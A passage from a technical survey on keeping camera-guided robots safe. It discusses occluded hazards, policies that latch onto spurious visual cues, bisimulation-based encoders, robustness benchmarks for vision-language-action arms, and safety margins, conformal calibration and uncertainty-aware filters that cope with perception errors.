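| Pedestrian emerging from behind parked cars | 14% | 66% |
| Cyclist emerging from behind a wall | 5% | 33% |
| Cyclist riding ahead in full view | 89% | 100% |

In the two tests with a hidden person, the best-placed roadside cameras would have allowed the car to avoid every collision. So the detector could recognise the person, but the car lacked the necessary view. A car using only its own camera could still do better than these figures, because the tests fixed its approach speed at up to 60 km/h. With the braking strength used, a car needs about 18 metres to stop from 60 km/h but only 4.5 from 30, so a policy that slowed down near parked cars would hit fewer people even with the same view.

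Contact forces are closer to the wax task, because a still image may not show them at all. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter*, Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to take an object out of a packed cabinet without pushing too hard. All 100 demonstrations stayed within the force limits, because the system stopped and discarded any that broke them. One policy learned from the camera, the arm's position and the suction gripper's pressure reading, and another also received force and touch readings.

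Over 40 trials each, the policy with force readings succeeded 80% more often than the one without and had far fewer failures from excessive force. Brouwer and colleagues also counted how often the arm met a force above the limit and then moved less than half a centimetre in the next 0.8 seconds. This happened 412 times without force readings and 22 times with them. The ratio overstates the difference in how well the policies reacted, because the policy without force readings also met forces above the limit more often. Evidently, demonstrations that always satisfy a constraint are not enough to teach it if the learner can't observe what the demonstrator was reacting to.

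Adding another camera may help less than adding a different type of sensor. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), adding wrist cameras to a robot's other cameras raised success on three tasks by 18 to 28 percentage points, while adding touch sensors instead raised it by 32 to 60 points. This comparison measured success, but a lack of touch sensing can also make a robot less safe. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) reports contact forces above 40 newtons in many runs of camera-only policies.

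Distance sensors often miss glass. Laser light can pass through a pane, so a robot's map may show open space where there is a glass wall. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that lasers detect glass reliably only at favourable angles and close range, and that ultrasonic, polarisation and thermal sensors help but add cost and complexity. A camera can often pick out the frame or edges. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined camera and laser data to map 85% of the glass in nine building-scale scenes. In *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance* (2026), a vision system designed for transparent laboratory glassware avoided collisions in 93.3% of real-robot trials. Glass is therefore often difficult but not impossible to detect, and better perception can recover much of what a standard sensor misses.

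A robot can also act to get the missing fact. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a drone that looks for possible panes of glass in its camera images, then flies slowly up to each one and touches it with a pair of flexible sensors. If the sensors bend, the drone adds the pane to its map and plans a route around it; otherwise, it treats the space as open. The drone touches only the possible panes it finds in its camera images, so it can still fly into one that it misses.

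## Trained policies in scenes that look different

The small robot may drive into a hazard that is in plain view of its camera. If it trained only on blue hazards, whether it avoids grey ones depends on which image features its network learned to use.

### How a colour comes to stand for a hazard

A made-up network with two inputs illustrates the problem. One input measures how blue a patch of the image is, and the other measures how much it looks like a flat disc. A hazard gives 3 for blue, because the colour fills the patch, and 1 for shape, because the outline is faint. The network multiplies blue by a weight b and shape by a weight s, and training should bring the total for a hazard to 10:

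3b + s = 10

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so b grows three times as fast as s. If both start at zero, training stops at b = 3 and s = 1. On a grey hazard the blue input is zero, so the total is 1 instead of 10. Weights of b = 0 and s = 10 would have recognised both blue and grey hazards, but they fit the training images no better than b = 3 and s = 1.

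Real networks are far more complicated, but they too tend to learn any cue that is easy to extract from the images and reliably accompanies the cost, even if it isn't part of the hazard. For example, if every hazard in training lay on pale floor, the policy could learn to avoid pale floor.

This can't be detected from good training results, because both pairs of weights fit the training images perfectly. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* reports that agents can fail dangerously in new environments even when they perform perfectly in their training environments. In a small grid world, simple changes such as combining several networks significantly reduced the number of catastrophes.

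More varied training images remove the ambiguity. If half the hazards are grey, the weights must satisfy both s = 10 and 3b + s = 10, so b must be 0. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* develops this idea by using several training environments to find a minimal set of causal variables. It links that set to bisimulation, a way of deciding which situations an agent can treat as the same.

### A safety benchmark with changing colours

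Lesy, Troch and colleagues built Distracting Safety Gymnasium to test safe reinforcement learning when the scene's appearance changes. An experimenter can recolour the goal, hazards and vases, either at the start of an episode or at every time step, and can replace the background with still images or videos. These changes don't move any object or alter the cost of touching it.

An agent can train with the changing colours, which tests learning, or meet them only after training, which tests transfer.

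Lesy and colleagues' own method, SAIR (Safety-Aware Invariant Representations), is based on bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every sequence of actions leads to the same rewards from both, with the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning Without Reconstruction*, turned this into a way to train an image encoder. For a given policy, a common form of the distance between two states s and s′ is

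d(s, s′) = |r − r′| + γ · W(next states from s, next states from s′)

Here r and r′ are the immediate rewards. If each state has only one possible successor, W is the distance d between the two successors. Otherwise, W is the smallest average distance over all ways of matching the possible successors of s with those of s′. Training adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the latent states of two images equals d.

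Suppose two images differ only in the colour of the floor. The rewards are equal, and the successors also differ only in floor colour, so d = γd. Since γ is less than 1, d must be zero, and the encoder learns to give both images the same latent state. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies in front of moving backgrounds and natural videos, and on a driving task with varied weather.

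However, this distance can be harmful in a safety task. A hazard zone in the Goal task neither blocks the robot nor reduces its reward. If the robot drives straight on, a scene with a hazard ahead gives the same rewards and motion as a scene without one, so the distance between the two scenes is zero. An encoder trained this way would learn to discard the hazard along with the colour of the floor. Once the policy avoids hazards, the detour delays the reward and the distance is no longer zero, but the policy cannot learn to avoid hazards that the encoder has discarded.

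SAIR therefore includes safety in the comparison. The simplest way to do this is to add the difference in cost:

d(s, s′) = |r − r′| + |c − c′| + γ · W(next states from s, next states from s′)

Two images now count as alike only if they lead to the same rewards, costs and futures. In the earlier example of a hazard five steps ahead, the distance between the scenes with and without the hazard is about 9.1 instead of zero.

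Lesy and colleagues report that SAIR outperforms existing safe reinforcement learning methods when the distractions keep changing. Their project page gives no figures for reward or constraint violations to support this, so it's unclear from the page whether the SAIR agents were safer, earned more reward, or both. They have not released SAIR's source code, but other researchers can use the released weights and evaluation scripts to measure how well the trained agents satisfy the constraints.

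Gains from bisimulation warrant some caution. Luo, Ni and Bacon (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, point out that bisimulation distances are hard to estimate accurately and that earlier evaluations looked mainly at the final reward. A method could therefore do well for reasons other than a good distance. The choice of distractions in the test also matters. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) evaluates agents on background videos kept out of training, which checks whether they ignore backgrounds in general or only the ones they have seen.

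Liang, Chen and Liu (2023), in *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, instead train the encoder to keep only what follows from the agent's own actions, partly because bisimulation struggles when rewards are rare. This removes a moving background, but it might also remove a pedestrian, who doesn't move in response to the robot's actions either.

### Hazards that were rare in training

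Cen and colleagues point out that constraints are hard to estimate because costs are rare. Estimation is even harder when a type of hazard hardly appeared in training.

Suppose only one in a thousand hazards is grey in the two-input network's training data, instead of half. Training still ends at b = 0 and s = 10 if it runs long enough. But the error on grey hazards shrinks about 11,000 times more slowly than the error on blue ones, because only a thousandth of the examples push the weights in the right direction and most of each push cancels out. Training would normally stop long before reaching those values, leaving a network that recognises blue.

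A limit on average cost gives the designer little warning that a policy ignores rare hazards. If a hazard appears in one episode in a hundred, and driving through it adds 100 to that episode's cost, ignoring it adds only 1 to the average. A policy whose other costs average 24 would still meet a limit of 25. The Lagrange multiplier responds to the same average, so it would hardly change.

Bisimulation with a cost term can fail on a rare hazard that the robot never entered during training, because every recorded cost near it is zero. Nothing then trains the encoder to separate images with the hazard from images without it, and a larger weight on the cost term wouldn't help because it would multiply zero. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* proposes extra rewards generated by the agent itself and limits on the size of the latent state, which make training more robust when rewards are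 sparse. These may keep the encoder from collapsing, but they can't supply the cost of a hazard the agent has never entered. In a simulator, the designer can place rare hazards more often than they occur in reality and measure the cost of each type separately.

### Robot arms after a camera moves

The largest recent tests of policies in changed scenes use robot arms. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, with no cost signal.

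Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, tested fourteen policies on simulated tasks with one sudden change halfway through, such as a moved target, a moved camera or different lighting. They matched each of these runs with an unchanged run that had identical actions up to the point of the change. For three of the policies, they also moved the camera before the task began. The table gives success rates over 1,000 cases per policy.

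| Policy | Original camera | Camera moved before the start | Camera moved during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

The first two policies are VLAs, and the third is a world-action model, which ties its actions to predictions about the scene. After the camera moved, all three had the information a person would need to do the task, so the difference between 1.3% and 68.8% comes from the policies. X-VLA reached only 36.0% even when the camera moved a quarter as far.

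Across all fourteen policies, changing the camera or adding sensor noise lowered success by 13 to 50 percentage points. Changes in appearance and clutter lowered it by 1 to 16 points, and lighting changes were among the milder ones. A likely reason is that new lighting leaves each object in the same place in the image, while moving the camera shifts all of them, so the policy's learned link between image position and arm movement no longer holds.

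Smaller policies trained on fewer demonstrations also succeed much less often when the scene changes. In *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?*, Li, Blank and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark LIBERO-Plus to test three policies trained without artificial variation in their images. The success rate of a diffusion policy, which produces a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, fell from 85.8% to 36.6%. The other two policies fell from 81.0% to 33.7% and from 67.7% to 29.5%. The lower rates are averages over six kinds of change, two of which, a different layout and a different starting state, alter the physical task as well as the image.

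These figures measure task success, not constraint violation. One change in LIBERO-MAX, an obstacle in the arm's path, lowered success by only 2 to 8 points. But the score depends only on whether the arm completes the task, so an arm that knocks the obstacle aside can still count as a success. The figures also don't show whether the failures were safe. Zhang, Jin and colleagues examined cases that a policy solved with the original camera position and when the camera moved during the task, but not when it moved before the start. In 74 of X-VLA's 106 such failures, the arm never came within 18 centimetres of the target, compared with only 2 of HiMem-WAM's 59. HiMem-WAM, the more successful policy, therefore failed mostly close to the objects, where an arm can do damage.

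Li and colleagues also found that one of their policies moved less like the demonstrations under every kind of change, even in the episodes where it succeeded. If the demonstrations were safe partly because of how the person moved, some of that safety may be lost while the success rate stays high. Measuring this loss requires counting violations, and benchmarks designed to do so have started to appear, such as *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which covers physical and semantic safety in VLAs.

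### Collisions with unfamiliar objects

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, counted collisions. Their filter receives camera images and a written constraint, such as "avoid the milk box", and processes both with the pretrained encoder of π0.5. Like Kim and colleagues' filter for the pan of wax, it estimates the lowest future safety score and replaces any action whose estimate is too low. The filter learned from exact distances in the simulator but doesn't receive them when it runs on images.

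They used a filter because adding a safety constraint to a VLA's instruction can have little effect on its actions.

In one task the arm moves a block to a goal, and in the other it wipes dirt off a table. Both tasks take place near objects the arm may have to avoid. Tabbara and colleagues first compared filters on familiar objects, using 50 scenes per task.

| Filter's input | Collisions, moving | Success, moving | Collisions, wiping | Dirt removed, wiping |
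|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Exact state | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| Cameras | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |

Using cameras instead of exact positions for the filter lowered success in the moving task without reducing safety. In the wiping task it reduced safety, but success was already low and hardly fell. The filter performed poorly even with exact positions, perhaps because one network had to handle every constraint. Separate filters for each object reduced wiping collisions to 18% with exact positions, but only to 58% with cameras.

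The next test changed the objects. Each scene contained two objects, and the constraint named one of them. In one run the controller steered the arm towards the named object, and in another towards the unnamed one, which the arm was allowed to touch. The familiar objects were a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book, and the unfamiliar ones were a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box.

| Task | Hit named object, familiar | Hit named object, unfamiliar | Touched unnamed object, familiar | Touched unnamed object, unfamiliar |
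|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 26% | 52% | 74% | 60% |
| Wiping | 38% | 56% | 56% | 70% |

Collisions doubled in the moving task and rose by about half in the wiping task. A filter that ignored the constraint would let the arm touch both objects equally often, so the gap between the two contact rates shows how well the filter distinguished the objects. In the moving task, the gap shrank from 48 points to 8, and chance might explain a gap that small. In the wiping task, it went from 18 points to 14. The filter hadn't distinguished those objects very well before and still did about as well, but it intervened less often.

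Tabbara and colleagues describe this as partial transfer to constraints the filter had not trained on. That seems generous for the moving task, where the filter still stopped the arm from hitting the named object about half the time, but stopped it from touching the harmless one almost as often. The instruction also contained a new name, so the filter may have failed partly because it had trouble connecting the words to the object, rather than seeing it.

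Changing only the colours did less harm in a third task, where the arm had to pick up blocks in a stated order. The controller always reached for a wrong block first, so every correct choice was due to the filter. With three blocks, the arm picked them up in the right order in 80% of episodes with familiar colours and 82% with two new ones. With four blocks, the rate fell from 64% to 44%.

Further tests with three blocks separated colour from shape. When two of the blocks became cylinders in new colours, the rate was 72%. It was 64% when the instruction wrongly called the cylinders cubes, which suggests that the filter could identify the blocks by colour. When a cube and a cylinder had the same colour, so that only shape could tell them apart, the rate was still 62%. The filter evidently used both cues, which may be why it performed better here than in the other tasks. The cylinders and new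 colours were new to the filter, but the pretrained encoder had probably seen yellow blocks and cylinders before.

### Making the policy less sensitive to appearance

A designer can try to detect unfamiliar scenes at run time, but that doesn't make the policy less fragile. The designer can instead change what the policy learns from.

Image augmentation randomly alters the training images but keeps the correct action or cost the same. The policy learns to ignore only the kinds of change included in training, much as robust training protected against the observation errors the designer had put in. Tomilin and colleagues trained all their image policies on CRAX with random shifts of a few pixels, and these policies still had trouble meeting the cost limit in the scenes they trained on. Such small shifts were unlikely to prepare them for grey hazards. Random recolouring might, but it would do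 harm where the constraint depends on colour, as with a red traffic light.

Pretraining on large and varied collections of images has a similar purpose, but it protects some policies much more than others. π0.5 and X-VLA are both pretrained, yet after the camera moved, π0.5 kept almost two-thirds of its success rate and X-VLA kept almost nothing. Designers also can't yet rely on a general vision-language model to recognise danger in a new scene. Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven such models 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The best one, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 95% of the safe images correctly but found only 56% of the violations, and missing a violation is the more dangerous mistake. Five of the others found fewer than one in ten. Newer models may do better.

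Masks remove the scene's appearance from the image before the policy receives it. In *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the segmentation model SAM3 to find the robot and the target object, painted each in a fixed colour, and made everything else black. They trained and ran the policy on these images. If the mask is correct, recolouring the table does not change the policy's input.

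| Task and change | Colour images, before | Colour images, after | Masks, before | Masks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, new cube colour | 98.7% | 62.9% | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| Lift a cube, new table colour | 98.7% | 18.4% | 98.7% | 90.7% |
| Grasp a toy brick, added clutter | 98.0% | 15.0% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Close a microwave, new table colour | 80.7% | 9.8% | 86.7% | 83.6% |
| Touch a marker (real robot), new surface | 61.7% | 23.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |

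The last row is an average over two new surfaces. Changing the colour of the table reduced the cube-lifting rate far more than changing the colour of the cube, although the table is irrelevant to the task. The policy had come to depend on the background, as the two-input network depended on blue.

Filling the target's mask with estimated depth instead of a flat colour helped further in some tasks. After the scene changed, it raised success on the microwave from 83.6% to 90.9% but made little difference to lifting the cube. Masks and depth also made SmolVLA, a small pretrained VLA, less sensitive to table colour. With colour images, its success at closing the microwave fell from 64% to 4% and 8% on two new table colours, while with masks and depth it fell from 84% to 78% and 76%.

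The table does not measure safety, and this version of the method could make a robot more dangerous. The method recovers success in clutter by painting every object except the target black. If one of those objects were a glass that the arm must not knock over, the policy would have no way to avoid it. The designer would have to give hazards their own mask, and any hazard that the segmentation model missed would still be missing from the policy's input. SAM3 needed extra training even to segment the robot. In one task, its gripper mask did not overlap the true one at all until Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it on images of the training scene, which raised the overlap to about 99%, including on new table colours. SAM3 might also miss a type of hazard that it had not been fine-tuned to segment.

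Masks would also be unlikely to help much after a camera move, because the painted shapes move in the image along with the objects.

*Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used masks only in training. The model learned to predict how the masks of the robot and the objects would change, and then worked from ordinary colour images. On four tasks with a real robot, it succeeded in 67.5% of trials in the original scene, 56.3% under different lighting, 42.5% with recoloured objects and 27.5% with a new tablecloth. The widely used VLA π0 succeeded in 38.8%, 17.5%, 26.3% and 13.8% under the same conditions. Predicting masks made the policy better overall, but a new tablecloth still cut its success rate by more than half. Learning to predict masks encourages a network to ignore the background but doesn't force it to, as painting the background black does.

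Cleaning up images may help a little when noise is the only change. Zhang, Jin and colleagues repaired noisy images before passing them to X-VLA. This raised its success rate under noise from 40.7% to 47.7%, still below the 66.7% it reached without noise.

Some constraints can be enforced without using the image. Li and colleagues replaced each movement that a trained policy proposed with the most similar one from a library of 256 demonstrated movements, then allowed a limited correction towards the original proposal. To impose a speed limit, they deleted the 64 fastest movements from the library. This reduced the share of commands above the limit from 28.4% to 11.9% without retraining or lowering the success rate. Halving the allowed correction reduced the share to 4.5% but lowered the success rate by 10 points. An unfamiliar background may change which movement the policy proposes, but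 the arm still carries out something close to a demonstrated one. This restricts how the arm moves but does not prevent collisions.

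## Safety margins and monitors for unreliable perception

An engineer can also accept that perception will sometimes be wrong and guard against its errors while the robot runs. The engineer can keep the robot further from danger, by a margin large enough to cover the likely error, or monitor for unfamiliar inputs and switch to a safer behaviour when one appears. Both methods leave the trained policy unchanged and usually reduce task performance somewhat.

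### A margin for measurement error

A filter based on a control barrier function allows an action u only if ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) at the true state x. A robot with a camera has only an estimate x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the error in x̂ never exceeds a known bound ε and make the inequality harder to satisfy:

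ḣ(x̂, u) ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + ε(a + b‖u‖)

The constants a and b limit how much the terms of the inequality can change when the state changes. So an error of size ε can make an action look safer than it is by at most the last term. Dean and colleagues prove that a controller that satisfies this inequality keeps the true state in the safe set, as long as the error stays within ε.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at a speed u that its controller sets directly. Let h be the distance to the wall and α(h) be h per second. With exact distances, the filter limits the speed in metres per second to the distance in metres. If the camera's estimate ĥ is right to within half a metre, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the limit becomes

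u ≤ ĥ − 0.5

When the robot estimates that the wall is 3 metres away, it may drive at 2.5 m/s, which is safe even if the wall is only 2.5 metres away. It brakes as the estimate shrinks and stops when the estimate reaches half a metre, where the true distance is between zero and one metre. So it never drives into the wall, but it may stop as much as a metre short.

Suppose fog makes the detector overestimate the distance by 1.2 metres. When the robot reaches the wall, the estimated distance is still 1.2 metres, so the filter allows a speed of 0.7 m/s and the robot hits the wall. The filter's calculation doesn't show that the error has exceeded the bound.

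A larger ε would cover the perception error in fog, but it might leave no action that satisfies the inequality, especially when b is above zero, because a stronger evasive action then has to meet a larger margin. Dean and colleagues derive how accurate perception must be for a safe action always to exist. In practice, their controller may violate the inequality at a high penalty when no action satisfies it, which weakens the guarantee.

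The test of the method used a simulated Segway whose tilt had to stay within limits. A model trained on 800 images estimated the tilt from a fixed camera. From the same starting point, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter, which assumed an error bound of ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound even in the scene used for training.

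*Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision* (2022) shows both sides of the trade-off in tests on a real four-legged robot. The robot walked towards a tree, a backpack, a chair and a glass window, using a stereo camera to measure distance. Without a margin, it overestimated the distance at some point in every test and walked into all four obstacles. A margin learned in advance kept it safe but stopped it from approaching as closely as intended.

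### How large the margin should be

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several ways to set the margin. A simulated drone with a constant error in its estimated state had to fly past an obstacle. The table shows results from 1,000 flights per filter at two error sizes.

| Filter | Collisions, small error | Collisions, large error | Timeouts, large error |
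|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 81.9% | 0.0% |
| No margin | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed small margin | 0.0% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Fixed large margin | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Self-adjusting margin | 0.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Action safe for every possible state | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Rober and colleagues' worst-case margin | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rober and colleagues' learned margin | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

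Requiring an action that is safe for every possible state prevents collisions but can make a robot hesitate. If a pillar is almost straight ahead, swerving left is best for some possible positions and swerving right for others. Rober and colleagues avoid this hesitation by assuming the worst about where the robot's current motion will take it, but choosing which way to swerve from the state estimate alone. Their learned version, which replaces the worst-case calculation with a network, is faster and less cautious but has no proof of safety.

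The experimenters then tested the learned margin on a real four-legged robot that estimated its position from its own motion. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a 15-centimetre sideways error. It collided in three of ten trials with the ordinary filter and in none with the learned margin, but ten trials are too few to rule out chance. They also set the error bound to cover the drift and the added error, neither of which an engineer would know in advance in an unfamiliar scene.

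A safety margin that ignores changes in estimation error can fail during a single run. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes a tracked robot that located itself with a camera and motion sensors. A fixed margin made it brake early. A margin that varied with the robot's safety value h, but not with the estimation error, became unsafe when that error changed. Yoo and colleagues' velocity margin for pedestrians, which their camera-based student copied, had no guaranteed error bound.

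Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, calculate a new margin for each input:

margin = φ × uncertainty score

Here φ is the largest ratio of true error to uncertainty score in the calibration data, after removing outliers. One version of the score measures how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ. Another version, SCOD, takes less computation and uses a single network to estimate how much an input differs from the training data. Neither version requires the true distance at run time.

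Yun and Azizan trained a simulated car's lidar perception on small round obstacles and tested it on larger squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 runs per filter.

| Filter | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive, several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0.0% |

The two adaptive filters were equally safe in this test, but one was far more useful. The SCOD margin covered the true distance only 21% of the time, so Dean and colleagues' theorem can't explain why the car never collided. The obstacles might have been easy to avoid with a little extra caution.

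In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot with a camera was trained on spheres in clear conditions. With the ordinary filter, it collided in 2% of trials in those conditions and in 97% of trials with a cube in simulated fog. Both adaptive margins reduced this to zero. However, the controller was designed to steer the robot towards the obstacle, and the robot had no goal to reach, so a filter that simply stopped it would have scored just as well.

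### Setting a margin from 50 runs

Conformal calibration sets the margin from recorded errors instead of an assumed bound. The engineer runs the robot n times and records R, the largest perception error in each run. Recording one error per run matters because errors in neighbouring frames tend to be similar. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give the standard rule, in which the margin is the

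⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of R₁, …, Rₙ

where δ is the permitted miss rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 50 runs and a miss rate of 10%, 0.9 × 51 = 45.9, so the margin is the 46th smallest error. If that error is 42 centimetres, a filter can use 42 centimetres as its ε.

The proof only involves counting. The next run brings the number of errors to 51. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank. It exceeds the margin only if it is one of the five largest, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. This holds however complicated the detector is. But 50 runs are too few for a miss rate of 1%, because the margin would have to be the 51st smallest of 50 errors. That rate requires at least 99 runs.

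The 90% is also an average over the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual failure predictors calibrated this way missed their target. With 50 runs per set, about 43% of sets give a margin that covers fewer than 90% of future runs, and about 11% give one that covers fewer than 85%.

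These figures assume that nothing about the scene has changed. Suppose all 50 calibration runs took place in daylight and the robot now works at dusk, when every error is larger than any in daylight. Each new error then ranks 51st, and the margin always fails. The robot can also cause a shift itself, because a new margin changes its route and the camera then records views that were absent from the calibration runs.

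### Versions that tolerate a limited shift

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that no method can keep its coverage under every possible change. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions. If that distance is 0.05, coverage of 90% can fall to 85%. The engineer can keep 90% coverage by calibrating for 95%, using the 49th smallest of the 50 errors. If the distance is 0.1, the engineer would have to calibrate for 100%, which no finite margin achieves. The distance is impractical to estimate directly, so an engineer rarely knows which case applies.

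*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that has to avoid moving pedestrians and vehicles, so the errors are in predicted movements instead of camera estimates. To reduce the shift, a generative model produces calibration data for the current conditions, such as the traffic density. The planner then adds an extra margin for the remaining difference between generated and real data. In simulation, a planner calibrated only on the original conditions had more violations. The guarantee requires that the planner can observe what has changed and that the remaining difference stays within a stated limit. The planner may be able to observe a change in traffic density, but probably not a change to an unfamiliar type of obstacle.

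Barber and colleagues instead give recent data more weight. This suits gradual changes such as nightfall, but not a car entering a tunnel, because none of the recent data come from the tunnel. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin after misses and narrows it after successes. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) combines it with barrier functions. Rahaman and colleagues object that adaptive versions guarantee only an average success rate over time. A 90% average allows 900 correct steps followed by 100 wrong ones, and the wrong ones could all come as the robot passes a person. Adaptive versions also require the robot to learn the true value soon after each estimate, which is often impossible with only a camera.

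Even valid calibration doesn't make a filter useful, as the rice-pouring robot showed by limiting spills while blocking most harmless movements.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

A safety margin depends on a usable estimate, but a filter that plans with a learned world model can get confident but wrong predictions about events the model has never encountered. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a forbidden zone. For an action that would take the car into the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside, so a filter using the model would have judged the action safe.

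Their filter extends the kind that guarded the pan of wax. Several networks, five in the robot-arm tasks, predict the next latent state from the current one and the proposed action, and u measures their disagreement. The measure leaves out randomness that the networks all expect. The safety score becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(τ − u)}

where ℓ(z) is the usual score for known failures, τ is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. When u exceeds τ, the score is negative, so the filter treats the prediction as a failure even if ℓ(z) is high. The filter looks ahead, so it also avoids actions that would lead to unfamiliar situations later.

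Seo and colleagues set τ by conformal calibration. In a task with stacked blocks, they used 100 familiar runs to guarantee that at least 95% of new familiar runs will have no more than 5% of their steps above τ. This limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses, since the calibration data contain none. The permitted false alarms can still be frequent. At ten decisions per second, a 5% rate averages one every two seconds.

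In the block task, a simulated arm had to remove the middle block of three without dropping the top one. The table shows 1,000 trials per filter for the first policy tested.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
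| Same, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The full filter halved the failures, and two-thirds of the failures it prevented became successes. With a second policy, trained by imitation, failures fell from 44% to 15%, but success rose only from 52% to 57% because most of the prevented failures became timeouts.

On a real robot arm playing *Jenga*, the experimenters replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with the full filter. All 50 sequences were dangerous, so the test gives little evidence of how often the filter would interrupt harmless play.

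The filter's error rates depend heavily on its threshold. In the driving simulation, with no examples of failure in training, the calibrated filter wrongly accepted 5% of unsafe states and rejected 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states accepted to 56%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states rejected to 15%.

Seo and colleagues also changed how the *Jenga* scene looked. When the target block had a new colour, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter still corrected an unsafe push. After larger visual changes, disagreement exceeded the threshold even for the backup action, so the robot halted. They demonstrate this with a few scenes and give no detection rates. Their method otherwise assumes a familiar starting situation and no visual distractions. Halting is a reasonable fallback for a robot arm beside a tower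 of blocks, but a drone can't stop flying in mid-air, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger.

### Steering back to familiar views

A robot can sometimes move back to where its policy works well instead of halting. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, added a recovery controller to two diffusion policies that used camera images. They score each position of the arm by multiplying how well the camera can see the target by how familiar the view is:

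familiarity = exp(−D²/2)

D is the distance between an image's features and those of the demonstration images, measured relative to the normal variation among the demonstration images. With 512 features, even a typical demonstration image would score almost zero, so the working version probably rescales D. Images for positions the demonstrations didn't visit come from a 3D reconstruction of the scene. When the arm approaches the edge of the high-scoring region, the controller makes the smallest correction that keeps the arm inside.

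The table gives success rates under two kinds of disturbance. In the first, the arm started from an unfamiliar position and was disturbed partway through the task; in the second, the scene contained new objects.

| Robot and policy | New start, without recovery | New start, with | New objects, without | New objects, with | Both, without | Both, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Crossway Diffusion | 83% | 99% | 51% | 90% | 48% | 90% |
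| Simulated, Diffusion Policy | 65% | 92% | 47% | 95% | 35% | 89% |
| Real, Crossway Diffusion | 50% | 82% | 52% | 84% | 42% | 84% |
| Real, Diffusion Policy | 50% | 80% | 48% | 84% | 45% | 83% |

Recovery also raised the real Crossway policy's success in familiar conditions from 62% to 86%, so part of the gain comes from correcting ordinary drift. The mathematical argument shows that an arm able to move freely can stay inside the region, but it assumes that the policy will succeed there. On the real arm, the policy still failed about one time in six.

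These success rates don't measure constraint violations, and recovery may not prevent collisions. The familiar region's images come from the demonstrations, so the region may not change when someone puts a glass in the arm's path. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that the controller can be too conservative in tight spaces.

### When the monitor and the policy use the same camera

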